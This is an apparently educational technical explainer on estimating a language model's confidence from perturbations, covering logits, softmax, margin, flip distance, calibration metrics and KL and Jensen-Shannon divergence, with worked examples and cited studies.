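# Estimating whether a language model's answer will change from perturbation divergence and hidden-state similarity

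## Hidden states, logits and perturbations

Perturbation-based confidence estimation is a family of methods for judging a language model's answer without an answer key. A researcher slightly perturbs the model or its input and measures how much the output changes. Some measures track the probability of the original answer, or whether the answer changes. Others compare the full probability distribution before and after the perturbation (Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence), or the hidden states that produce those probabilities (cosine similarity and L2 distance). All of them are based on the idea that an answer deserves less trust if a small perturbation can change it.

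Such a signal is needed because two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them marks its doubtful answers, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They reviewed the public documentation of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no figure for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

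### From hidden state to top token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44 or "the" with probability 0.33, while "your" and "that" share most of the rest. To produce a longer answer, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

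The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and turns it into a new one. The vector that the last layer produces at the final position is the final hidden state, h. The earlier text can affect the choice of the next token only through this vector.

The output matrix W turns h into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. W has one row per token, and each row is as long as h. To compute the logit for token v, the model multiplies h by the row w_v, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The vector of all the logits is z = Wh. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* displays this matrix for one small model, where it has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million in total.

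Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

These probabilities form the output distribution. The token with the highest probability is the top token, or argmax.

An example small enough to work by hand has three tokens, A, B and C, and a final hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, 1).

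| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | w_A = (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.721 |
| B | w_B = (0, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.265 |
| C | w_C = (-1, 0) | -2 | 0.135 | 0.013 |

The top token is A. If A, B and C are the options of a multiple-choice question, that token is the whole answer. In a longer response, a different token early on may lead to a different answer, or it may only change the wording.

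Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a gap of 1 always makes the higher token e times as probable as the lower one. The example also omits the normalisation that real models apply between the last layer and the output matrix. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes this step: the model divides the vector by its own scale and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Doubling the vector before normalisation therefore leaves the logits essentially unchanged, while doubling it afterwards doubles them. Anyone who reports a perturbation of "the hidden state" needs to say whether it was applied before or after normalisation.

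### Margin and entropy

The margin is one measure of how concentrated an output distribution is. It is the top token's logit minus the runner-up's, here 2 - 1 = 1. Some papers, including *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), instead use "margin" for the gap between the two tokens' probabilities, which is 0.456 in the example. The choice matters most for very confident predictions, because the probability gap cannot exceed 1, while the logit gap has no upper limit.

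Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = -Σ_v p_v ln p_v

The entropy H is zero when one token has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely. In the example, H is 0.645, against a maximum of ln 3 = 1.099. The entropy and the margin don't always change together. Raising C's logit from -2 to 1 leaves the margin at 1 but increases the entropy to 0.975, because C is now as likely as B.

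### Where a perturbation enters, and in which direction

A perturbation is a deliberate change at some point on the path from text to top token. The earliest point is the prompt. Bao and colleagues give a model each problem in seven altered forms that keep its meaning, including a rephrasing, a dialogue between Alice and Bob, a table of answer options and a Chinese translation. The next points are the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer runs, and the activations, the vectors that pass between layers. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) changes the activations with steering vectors, fixed directions that shift how ambiguous the model rates an input. A researcher can also alter the weights, the numbers learned in training (including W), or add a small vector Δh to the final hidden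 state and compute softmax(W(h + Δh)).

The last option, perturbing h, takes the least compute because only the multiplication by W has to run again. But it tests only the final step of the computation, not the steps that produced h. Rewording one sentence in the prompt could move h much further than any Δh the researcher tried. Rewording the prompt is also the only one of these tests that someone can run through a chat window, because the others require access to the model's internals.

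The perturbation's direction can be random, which is the simplest choice, or it can follow a gradient, the direction in which some quantity changes fastest. The direction that lowers token A's probability fastest is the average of all the rows of W, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, minus w_A. In the example, the average row is (0.708, 0.265), so this direction is (-0.292, 0.265). A step of length 1 in this direction moves h to about (1.26, 1.67), and B becomes the top token.

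In two dimensions, a random step of the same length makes B the top token in exactly a quarter of all directions. In 768 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.036 along any one direction, so most random steps barely change the gap between the logits of A and B. An answer that survives random noise may well change under a gradient step of the same size, so reporting only that it "survived a perturbation of length 1" is not very informative. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient steps in its method, CCPS.

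### Stability, uncertainty and correctness

Stability is whether the answer changes under a stated disturbance, uncertainty is how unsure the model is, and correctness is whether the answer is right. People often confuse the three, but knowing one is not enough to determine the others.

Stability is meaningful only relative to a specific perturbation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4.1 returned the same wrong option in every run, regardless of who ran it. When the order of the options was shuffled, however, the content of its majority answer stayed the same in only 56% of the cases tested. Comparing accuracy before and after a perturbation does not measure stability either, because flips (changes of answer) in opposite directions cancel. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) puts GPT-4.1's accuracy on one question set at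 76.3% for the original wording and 73.7% for the majority answer over paraphrases. This small drop could hide many flips in both directions, so the paper's metrics count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips separately.

Uncertainty, as measured by margin or entropy, is a property of a single output distribution, without any perturbation. It can be high even when the model lacks no relevant knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input (such as a question with several valid answers), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and could be reduced with more training data. Either kind can flatten the output distribution, so a flat distribution doesn't show which kind is present.

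Uncertainty does not determine stability either. Two models can output identical probabilities even though one needs a change in h ten times as large to alter its answer. If we multiply every row of W in the example by ten and shrink h to (0.2, 0.1), the logits are still 2, 1 and -2, so the probabilities, margin and entropy do not change. But a step of length 0.1 in h now changes the logits as much as a step of length 1 did before.

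A model's answer can be wrong even when its margin and stability are high. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a word problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims, and he earns $60 for trimming 12 trees. The model had to work out how many branches he trimmed per tree. With some worked examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 20, with a margin of 3.25 and a stability of 8.20. Stability here is an estimate of how far h can move before the output distribution shifts by a set amount. Adding the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week made the answer wrong but raised the margin to 5.23 and the stability to 46.97. A third version kept the remark but replaced the worked examples with an instruction to set up equations. The answer was again wrong, with a margin of 11.29 and a stability of about 49,450.

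The model was more confident in the wrong answers than in the right one, and the wrong answers were more stable, at least at the final hidden state. One stray sentence in the prompt was enough to change the right answer. However, Liu and colleagues typically took such measurements just before the first digit of the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then the number may already be in the text, which makes the last step close to copying, so a token can be very hard to change even if the reasoning that led to it was fragile.

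The opposite also occurs. Bao and colleagues show a competition problem that Qwen3-8B, another small open model, solved in its original form. Across the seven altered forms, it chose the right option twice and the same wrong option three times, and it gave no readable answer twice.

Neither pattern is confined to small models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions under ten kinds of alteration, and sorted 23,170 observations by whether the answer was right and whether it held steady. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 were steady. But by their counts, about 6% of steady answers were wrong, compared with 34% of unsteady ones, so stability carries some information about correctness.

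### Measuring how good a score is

A confidence score is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Researchers evaluate these scores with three standard metrics, which require a set of answers known to be right or wrong and the score for each.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

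Expected calibration error (ECE) grades the numbers themselves. Calibration means that among answers with a score of 0.7, about 70% are right. To compute ECE, sort the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and take the gap between average score and accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b - average score_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average of (score - outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

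Suppose a model gives four answers, the first two right and the last two wrong, and three methods score them.

| Method | Scores for the four answers | AUROC | ECE (ten bins) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.466 |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spread | 0.95, 0.85, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.0125 |

The inflated method ranks perfectly, since both right answers score above both wrong ones. But its scores are far too high as probabilities. All four fall in the top bin, where the average score is 0.975 and the accuracy is 0.5. The constant method has a perfect ECE but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is a known weakness of ECE, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer the Brier score on this point because a method can't minimize it just by repeating the overall accuracy. ECE also depends on the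 binning. If all four answers are put in one bin, the spread method's ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.

Real methods can also have the same AUROC but different ECE, though they differ less starkly. On a multiple-choice test with Llama 3.1 8B, Khanmohammadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 77.1% for both CCPS and the earlier method LitCab, but an ECE of 6.5% for CCPS and 10.9% for LitCab.

Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of a score leaves its AUROC unchanged. Such a rescaling can still change the Brier score a great deal, so a researcher with enough answers already marked right or wrong could turn the inflated scores into the spread ones. Rescaling can't fix a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

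Perturbation measures such as divergences and distances are not probabilities. AUROC applies to them directly, once the researcher has decided which end of the scale should mean "right". ECE and the Brier score apply only after the raw measure has been converted into a number between 0 and 1 that is meant as a probability. AUROC also works for any yes-or-no outcome, so a paper may use it to grade predictions that an answer will change or predictions that it is wrong. A high AUROC for predicting change is no evidence of a high AUROC for predicting error.

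## Log-probability change, flips and the distance to a flip

Suppose a model has picked token t, and a researcher then moves the final hidden state from h to h + Δh. The log-probability drop compares the probability of t before and after the move:

drop = ln p_t(h) - ln p_t(h + Δh)

A positive drop means t has become less likely. Because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, a drop of 0.69 means the probability has halved, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

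The flip indicator is 1 if the top token changes and 0 if it doesn't. Like the drop, it describes a single perturbation of a fixed size. The flip distance along a direction d, a vector of length 1, is the smallest step s at which h + s·d has a different top token from h. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compute all three measures for every token of an answer, and take d from the gradient of the loss.

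### The gradient at the final hidden state

The loss for token t is -ln p_t, so a rise in the loss and a drop in log-probability are the same quantity. Writing out the softmax gives

L = -z_t + ln Σ_v exp(z_v)

A small increase in the logit z_v raises the second term by p_v times that increase. If v happens to be t, the first term also falls by the full increase. A step Δh changes each z_v by w_v · Δh, and adding up these effects over the vocabulary gives the gradient of the loss at h:

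J = (Σ_v p_v w_v) - w_t

For token A in the three-token example, this is the vector (-0.292, 0.265) given earlier. Its length is 0.394, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction d = (-0.740, 0.673).

The length of J is the rate at which the drop starts to grow. A step of 0.01 along d costs A about 0.004 in log-probability. To see what the length depends on, collect the terms for all tokens other than t:

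J = (1 - p_t) × (r - w_t)

Here r is the average row of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. As p_t approaches 1, the factor 1 - p_t shrinks the gradient toward zero. In the example, 1 - p_A is 0.279 and the distance from w_A to r is 1.416, so the gradient's length is 0.394. If A had a probability of 0.99 and B and C kept their proportions, the length would be 0.014. A short gradient is therefore largely another sign of a high p_t.

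Khanmohammadi and colleagues record this length as a separate measure, but they rescale J to length 1 before taking any steps, so the steps are the same length for high- and low-probability tokens. If J is exactly zero, it gives no direction, so they leave h unchanged.

### Closed forms along a ray

The gradient describes only very small steps. For larger ones a researcher could simply try several values of s, but the output layer is linear, so there are exact formulas. Along the ray h + s·d, each logit is a straight line in s:

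z_v(s) = z_v + s (w_v · d)

*FLIP* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, derives the same relation, which is exact for steps at the output layer. At earlier layers the relation is only a first-order approximation, because the change must pass through the rest of the network. It is also approximate for steps taken before normalisation, so the formulas below apply to steps taken after it.

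A competitor v overtakes t where their two lines cross. The flip distance is the first such crossing:

s* = min over v of (z_t - z_v) / ((w_v - w_t) · d), counting only tokens v with (w_v - w_t) · d > 0

The numerator is the gap that v has to close, and the denominator is the rate at which the gap closes. If the denominator is zero or negative, v never catches up. In the example, B closes its gap of 1 at a rate of 1.413 and C closes its gap of 4 at a rate of 1.480, so the crossings are at 0.708 and 2.70. The flip distance is the smaller of these, 0.708, where B becomes the top token.

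The minimum has to run over the whole vocabulary because the runner-up isn't always the first token to overtake the top one. Along the direction (-0.707, -0.707), the logits of A and B fall at the same rate, so B never overtakes A, but C does at a step of 2.83. Some directions produce no flip at any distance. In the example, they make up three eighths of the circle, from straight down to the upper-right diagonal. A nonzero gradient J always leads to a flip at some distance, because J is a weighted average of the differences w_v - w_t, and at least one of those differences must point partly the same way as J.

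The log-probability also has a closed form:

ln p_t(s) = z_t + s (w_t · d) - ln Σ_v exp(z_v + s (w_v · d))

The first two terms form a straight line in s, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in s. Subtracting a convex function from a line gives a concave one, so the log-probability falls faster and faster along the gradient. The drop has slope Σ_v p_v(s) (w_v · d) - w_t · d, and as s grows, probability moves towards the tokens whose logits rise fastest. Once a single token has nearly all the probability, the slope levels off and the drop grows linearly.

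| Step s | p_A | p_B | Drop for A | First-order estimate, s × length of J | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.418 | 0.25 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.708 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.39 | 0.28 | tie |
| 1 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.63 | 0.39 | B |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.821 | 1.70 | 0.79 | B |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.909 | 3.01 | 1.18 | B |

Concavity also means that the first-order estimate never exceeds the true drop, and by step 2 it is less than half of it. Between steps 2 and 3 the drop grows by 1.31, close to the 1.413 per step at which B gains on A.

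C's logit rises slightly faster than B's, so C overtakes B as the top token at a step of about 45, even though C started with a probability of 1.3%. When the step is large enough, W and the chosen direction determine the top token regardless of the starting logits. A flip after a very large step is therefore poor evidence about how close the model was to a different answer.

### Near misses

In the example, the drop is 0.387 at step 0.70 and the flip indicator is 0. At step 0.71, the drop is 0.394 and the indicator is 1. The indicator would also be 0 if nothing had changed, and 1 if the answer had flipped by a wide margin.

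The log-probability drop has the opposite weakness, since it measures the change in t but ignores competing tokens. If t falls from 0.99 to 0.40 and hundreds of tokens share the rest, the drop is 0.91, yet t may still be the most likely token. With a single competing token, the answer flips when t falls from 0.501 to 0.499, a drop of only 0.004.

A small enough or large enough drop does determine whether the top token changes. A token with more than half the probability is always the top token, so a flip requires a drop of at least ln(2p_t), or 0.37 for A. A token with less than 1/V of the probability, where V is the vocabulary size, can't be the top token, so a drop above ln(V·p_t) guarantees a flip. For A, that limit is 0.77 with three tokens but 10.5 with a vocabulary of 50,257, so with the larger vocabulary, any drop between 0.37 and 10.5 may or may not cause a flip.

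Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves a related bound for the whole distribution. If the top token changes, the total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) must be at least half the original gap between the top two probabilities, because the old top token's loss and the new one's gain must together cover that gap. For A and B the gap is 0.456, so at least 0.228 of the probability has to move. A has lost 0.234 at the tie in the table, so the bound is nearly tight here. Felicio compared 19 open models with compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of themselves, and the bound held at all 2.76 million flips in the part of the data used to check it.

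Flips can also come from rounding. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the possible logit values in Felicio's models were 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, so the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at up to 6.21% for some combinations of model and text. The flip distance at a tie is zero, so even an irrelevant change can determine which token is chosen. Ties accounted for most of the flips from the smallest perturbations, so Felicio recomputed the output layer in 32-bit precision before analysing margins.

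### Why the margin is not a distance

The margin is measured in logits and the flip distance in units of h. The shortest step in any direction that brings token v level with t is

(z_t - z_v) / |w_t - w_v|

or the logit gap divided by the distance between the two rows. For A and B this is 1/√2 = 0.707, just under the 0.708 found along the gradient. The two nearly coincide because B has 95% of the probability that A lacks, so lowering A is almost the same as moving towards B.

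With several strong rivals, the gradient direction can differ from the direction to the nearest boundary. For example, if h = (1, 0), w_A stays at (1, 0), and A has two rivals with the rows (0, 1) and (0, -1), the gradient direction points midway between the rivals. Moving that way reaches a tie only after a step of 1, although the nearest boundary is still 0.707 away.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) perturbs hidden states to switch the model from one named token to another, following the difference between the two logits. It contrasts this with raising only the new token's logit. In the running example, a push along w_B alone needs a step of 1 because it leaves A's logit unchanged.

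The margin gives only the numerator of the distance formula. If B's row changes but its logit stays at 1, the probabilities, entropy and margin stay the same, but the denominator can change.

| Row of B | Logit of B | Margin | Shortest distance to a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, -0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.79 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| (-2, 5) | 1 | 1 | 0.171 |

The distance to a flip varies tenfold. If two tokens have similar rows, most movements of h raise or lower their logits together, so h has to move further to close a given gap between them. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the rows of ten competing tokens closer together or further apart while holding the probabilities fixed, and their stability measure, the Token Constraint Bound, changed in the predicted order for 90% of prompts.

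Multiplying all logits by 2 also doubles the margin without changing the distance to a flip. Every crossing point on a given ray stays in place because the numerator and the denominator of the distance both double. A reported margin of 3 therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale of W and the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax.

Which measure predicts flips better depends on where the disturbance enters and how its size is set. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, studied the unintended disturbance caused by batching. When a computer processes a prompt together with others, it may add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding errors. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and found 62 flips in 32,640 predictions. All 62 were among the 1,405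 predictions with a margin below 0.05. The typical size of this noise, measured in logits, hardly varied between predictions, so the margin alone was enough to identify those at risk.

Whether a disturbance of fixed size in the hidden vector flips the answer should depend on how sensitive the margin is to changes in the vector, as well as on the margin itself. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, tested this on models that first generate a vector for each position and then decode the vectors into tokens. They divided each margin by its local sensitivity to changes in the vectors to estimate the distance to a flip. For perturbations along the gradient, a score based on this estimate and the size of the perturbation predicted flips with an AUROC between 0.806 and 1.000 across nine conditions, compared with 0.423 to 0.859 for the raw margin.

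Much of that lead arose because the raw margin doesn't account for the size of the perturbation. When Du and Ma added the size to it, the advantage of the estimated distance shrank to between 0.004 and 0.075, which was within the statistical uncertainty in four of the nine conditions. For random directions, the estimated distance had no consistent advantage. Perturbations shorter than the estimated distance can still flip a token, as 27 of 198 gradient perturbations did. Dividing by the sensitivity gives only a first-order approximation because Du and Ma's decoder is a whole network, whereas the formula for a linear output layer is exact.

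### Origins in image classification

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an earlier version of the flip distance for image classifiers. It defined a classifier's robustness at a given image as the length of the smallest change to the image that alters the label the classifier assigns. For a linear classifier, the images that share a label fill a region with flat faces, at most one for each rival label. The distance to the nearest face is the gap between two labels' scores divided by the distance between their weight vectors. This is the shortest-distance formula above with an image in place of h.

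A deep network's decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool approximates the network by a linear classifier at the current image, steps to that classifier's nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. For GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network, it found changes averaging 0.19% of the length of the image vector. An earlier method that takes a single gradient-based step needed 4.7%, which would make the network seem about 25 times as robust.

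Even DeepFool can overstate the distance to the boundary. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, but *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that DeepFool's perturbations don't reliably do this. Finding the distance at a language model's final hidden state requires no search, but a perturbation made earlier in the network can again overstate it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to find and repair weaknesses in classifiers, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues use the distance as evidence about whether an answer is right. They explicitly distinguish their perturbations from attacks that look for the smallest damaging change. In the scorer they trained, a larger flip distance consistently raised the confidence score.

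### Flipped tokens and changed answers

When an answer is longer than a single option letter, a token can flip without changing the answer. The log-probability of a fixed answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the drops at each token also add up, and a long answer tends to have a larger total drop than a short one. A long answer also has more token positions where the flip distance could be small. Differences in total drop or smallest flip distance between answers of different lengths are therefore partly due to length.

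In a standard transformer, later positions don't reuse the final hidden state, so perturbing it can affect later text only by changing which token the software picks. Khanmohammadi and colleagues keep the original answer in place and perturb the final hidden state for each token separately. Their flips therefore show where the model would have chosen a different token, but not what it would have written next.

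Often the continuation would have meant the same if the token had flipped. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) starts from the expectation that most plausible substitutions change only surface features, while a few change the content of what follows, as when Billy wakes up in a spaceship instead of a hotel. Flipping a fragile token does not necessarily have this larger effect. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) criticises methods that look for such forks at high-entropy positions, because they also pick out places where the model is only choosing between "company" and "company's".

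The same objection applies to the drop. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how token probabilities in a written-out solution shift when the model also receives extra information, such as a correct or an incorrect reference solution. Replaceable words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" shifted most. Full stops at the end of sentences also shifted a lot, while decimal points barely shifted. A misplaced decimal point changes a numerical answer, but a different opening word usually doesn't, so the most sensitive token is probably not a reliable sign of where the answer could go wrong.

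Still, rare flips add up over a long answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 0.19% of tokens flipped for Qwen2.5-0.5B. If flips were independent, 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one at that rate. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 53.8% of responses differed somewhere between the two ways of running the model. This counts any difference in wording, so it is an upper limit on the share of changed answers. Training the model to keep wider margins reduced the share of differing responses to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

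*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) measured how often suppressing a single prompt word changed a model's final answer to GSM8K questions. It suppressed the word inside Qwen-3.5-4B, another small open model, and let the model write a new solution. The reasoning changed in substance in 29.4% of cases, according to a second model acting as judge. The final answer changed in 23.0% of cases. Changes from wrong to right (13.5%) were about three times as common as changes from right to wrong (4.6%), and the remaining 4.9% were from one wrong answer to another. Because the word stayed suppressed throughout the new solution, these figures don't isolate the effect of one flipped token.

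The number of flips doesn't determine their effect on accuracy either. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of tokens on GSM8K. One reduced accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

We can test directly whether a particular flip matters by making it and letting the model continue. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* substitutes a likely alternative at one position and generates several continuations from there. This test can tell a synonym from a real fork, but it requires generating several solutions for each position, while the flip distance needs only one multiplication by W.

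## KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The log-probability drop describes one token, and the flip indicator describes only the top of the ranking. A divergence compares two whole output distributions in a single number. Let p be the output distribution before a perturbation and q the one after it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p_v ln(p_v / q_v)

The logarithm in each term is the log-probability drop for token v. KL is therefore the average drop over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the three-token example, after a step of 1 along the gradient, A's log-probability drops by 0.626, while B's rises by 0.787 and C's by 0.854. Weighted by the original probabilities of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013, these changes give a KL of 0.231. At a step of 0.5, KL is 0.055.

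KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One bit equals ln 2 nats, or about 0.693 nats.

KL weights each answer's change in log-probability by that answer's probability, so a large drop for an unlikely answer hardly affects it. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems in four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and used a computer algebra system to confirm that the detail can't affect the answer. One problem asks for the torque on a wrench and also mentions the torque on a separate wrench nearby. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8 N·m every time, and assigned a probability of about 5 × 10^-15 to the correct answer, 6.928 N·m. Changing the nearby wrench's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 2 nats, which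 adds only about 10^-14 nats to the KL over possible answers.

### The two directions of KL

Swapping p and q changes the KL divergence. Suppose a perturbation moves a two-token distribution from p = (0.99, 0.01) to q = (0.70, 0.30). KL(p‖q) is 0.31 nats, while KL(q‖p) is 0.78. The second token has become 30 times as likely. KL(p‖q) weights that change by the token's original probability, 0.01, while KL(q‖p) weights it by the new probability, 0.30.

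KL(p‖q) is large when the perturbed model gives almost no probability to a token that the original model favoured, and KL(q‖p) is large in the reverse case. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use KL(p‖q), which suits a test of whether the model keeps its original answer. Some papers report only "the KL divergence" without specifying the direction, but the two values can differ by a factor of ten or more for large perturbations.

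KL(p‖q) also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if q_v is zero for any token v with p_v above zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a computer may round a tiny probability to zero, so computing KL from log-probabilities is safer.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and averages the results:

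JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence stays the same when p and q are swapped, and it is at most ln 2. Each m_v is the average of p_v and q_v, so it is at least half of p_v. The ratio p_v/m_v is therefore at most 2, and its logarithm at most ln 2. The same holds for q, so neither KL term can exceed ln 2. JS is their average, so it can't exceed ln 2 either. It equals ln 2 only when no token has nonzero probability under both distributions.

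At step 1 in the example, the midpoint is (0.554, 0.424, 0.022). The two KL terms are 0.060 and 0.057, which average to a JS of 0.058 nats. In bits, the same JS is 0.084 and the maximum is 1. Some software returns the square root of JS, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.241 here when JS is in nats. A reported value of 0.24 could therefore mean a small shift if it is the distance, or a fairly large one if it is the divergence.

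### Small steps

For small steps, both divergences reduce to the same quantity. Let a_v = w_v · d be the rate at which a step along d raises the logit of token v. Substituting the softmax formula into KL gives

KL(p‖q) = ln Σ_v exp(z_v + s a_v) - ln Σ_v exp(z_v) - s Σ_v p_v a_v

Now expand the first term in powers of s. Its value at s = 0 cancels the second term. Its slope there is Σ_v p_v a_v, which cancels the third. Its second derivative is the variance of a_v under p, so what remains for small s is

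KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ s² F, where F = Σ_v p_v a_v² - (Σ_v p_v a_v)²

F is the Fisher information along d, which measures how unevenly the step moves the logits of high-probability tokens. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives the matching result for the logits themselves. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the approximation for KL(p‖q) in *FishBack*, and Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove it for KL(q‖p) in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. Both directions of KL have the same leading term, so the choice between them doesn't matter for small steps.

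JS is about a quarter of KL. It averages two KL terms, each covering half the displacement between p and q because it is measured to their midpoint m. KL grows with the square of the displacement, so each term is about a quarter of the full KL.

In the example, F along the gradient is 0.403.

| Step s | KL(p‖q) | ½ s² F | KL(q‖p) | JS | JS / KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
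| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.201 | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.907 | 0.806 | 0.762 | 0.191 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 5.04 | 1.26 | 0.351 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 80.6 | 1.37 | 0.365 | 0.02 |

For steps up to 1, JS is within a few per cent of KL divided by four. Because this ratio is nearly fixed, KL and JS rank answers in nearly the same order, so a confidence score that already includes one gains almost nothing from the other. Like the gradient's length, both also partly duplicate the information in the top token's probability. If A had probability 0.99, F along this direction would be only 0.020.

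F depends heavily on the direction of the step. Wang and colleagues computed the corresponding matrix at four intermediate layers of GPT-2 Small, where a hidden state has 768 numbers. Its eigenvalues, which give F along the matrix's principal directions, fell by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred. Two small steps of equal length can therefore produce KL values that differ by the same factor.

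A perturbation can be measured by its KL instead of its length. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses the KL between output distributions as its measure of distance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares interventions that have the same average KL on neutral sentences, but cautions that they may not disrupt a particular task equally.

### Large steps

In the table, ½ s² F is below the true KL up to step 2 and far above it by step 20. Entesari and colleagues point out that the approximation is only local and neither quantity is an upper bound on the other in general. For large steps, KL grows about linearly, like the drop in log-probability, while the approximation grows with the square of the step size.

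KL and JS also behave differently here. Between steps 5 and 20, A's probability falls from 0.002 to about 10^-12. This raises KL(p‖q) from 3.83 to 19.2 nats, even though A was already very unlikely at step 5, while JS rises only from 0.351 to 0.365. For large steps, KL mainly reflects how improbable the old answer has become, whereas JS depends on how much the two distributions still overlap. JS is still well below ln 2 at step 20 because B, the new top token, had a probability of 0.265 under the original model.

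Khanmohammadi and colleagues take five steps of lengths 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. These are all large in the three-token example. In a real model, whether a step is large depends on the scale of W and on how probable the original token is, so the same five steps may be small for one answer and large for another.

KL(p‖q) has an exact relationship with two other measures, and it holds at any step size. When d is the normalised gradient for token t,

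KL(p‖q) = drop for t - s × length of J

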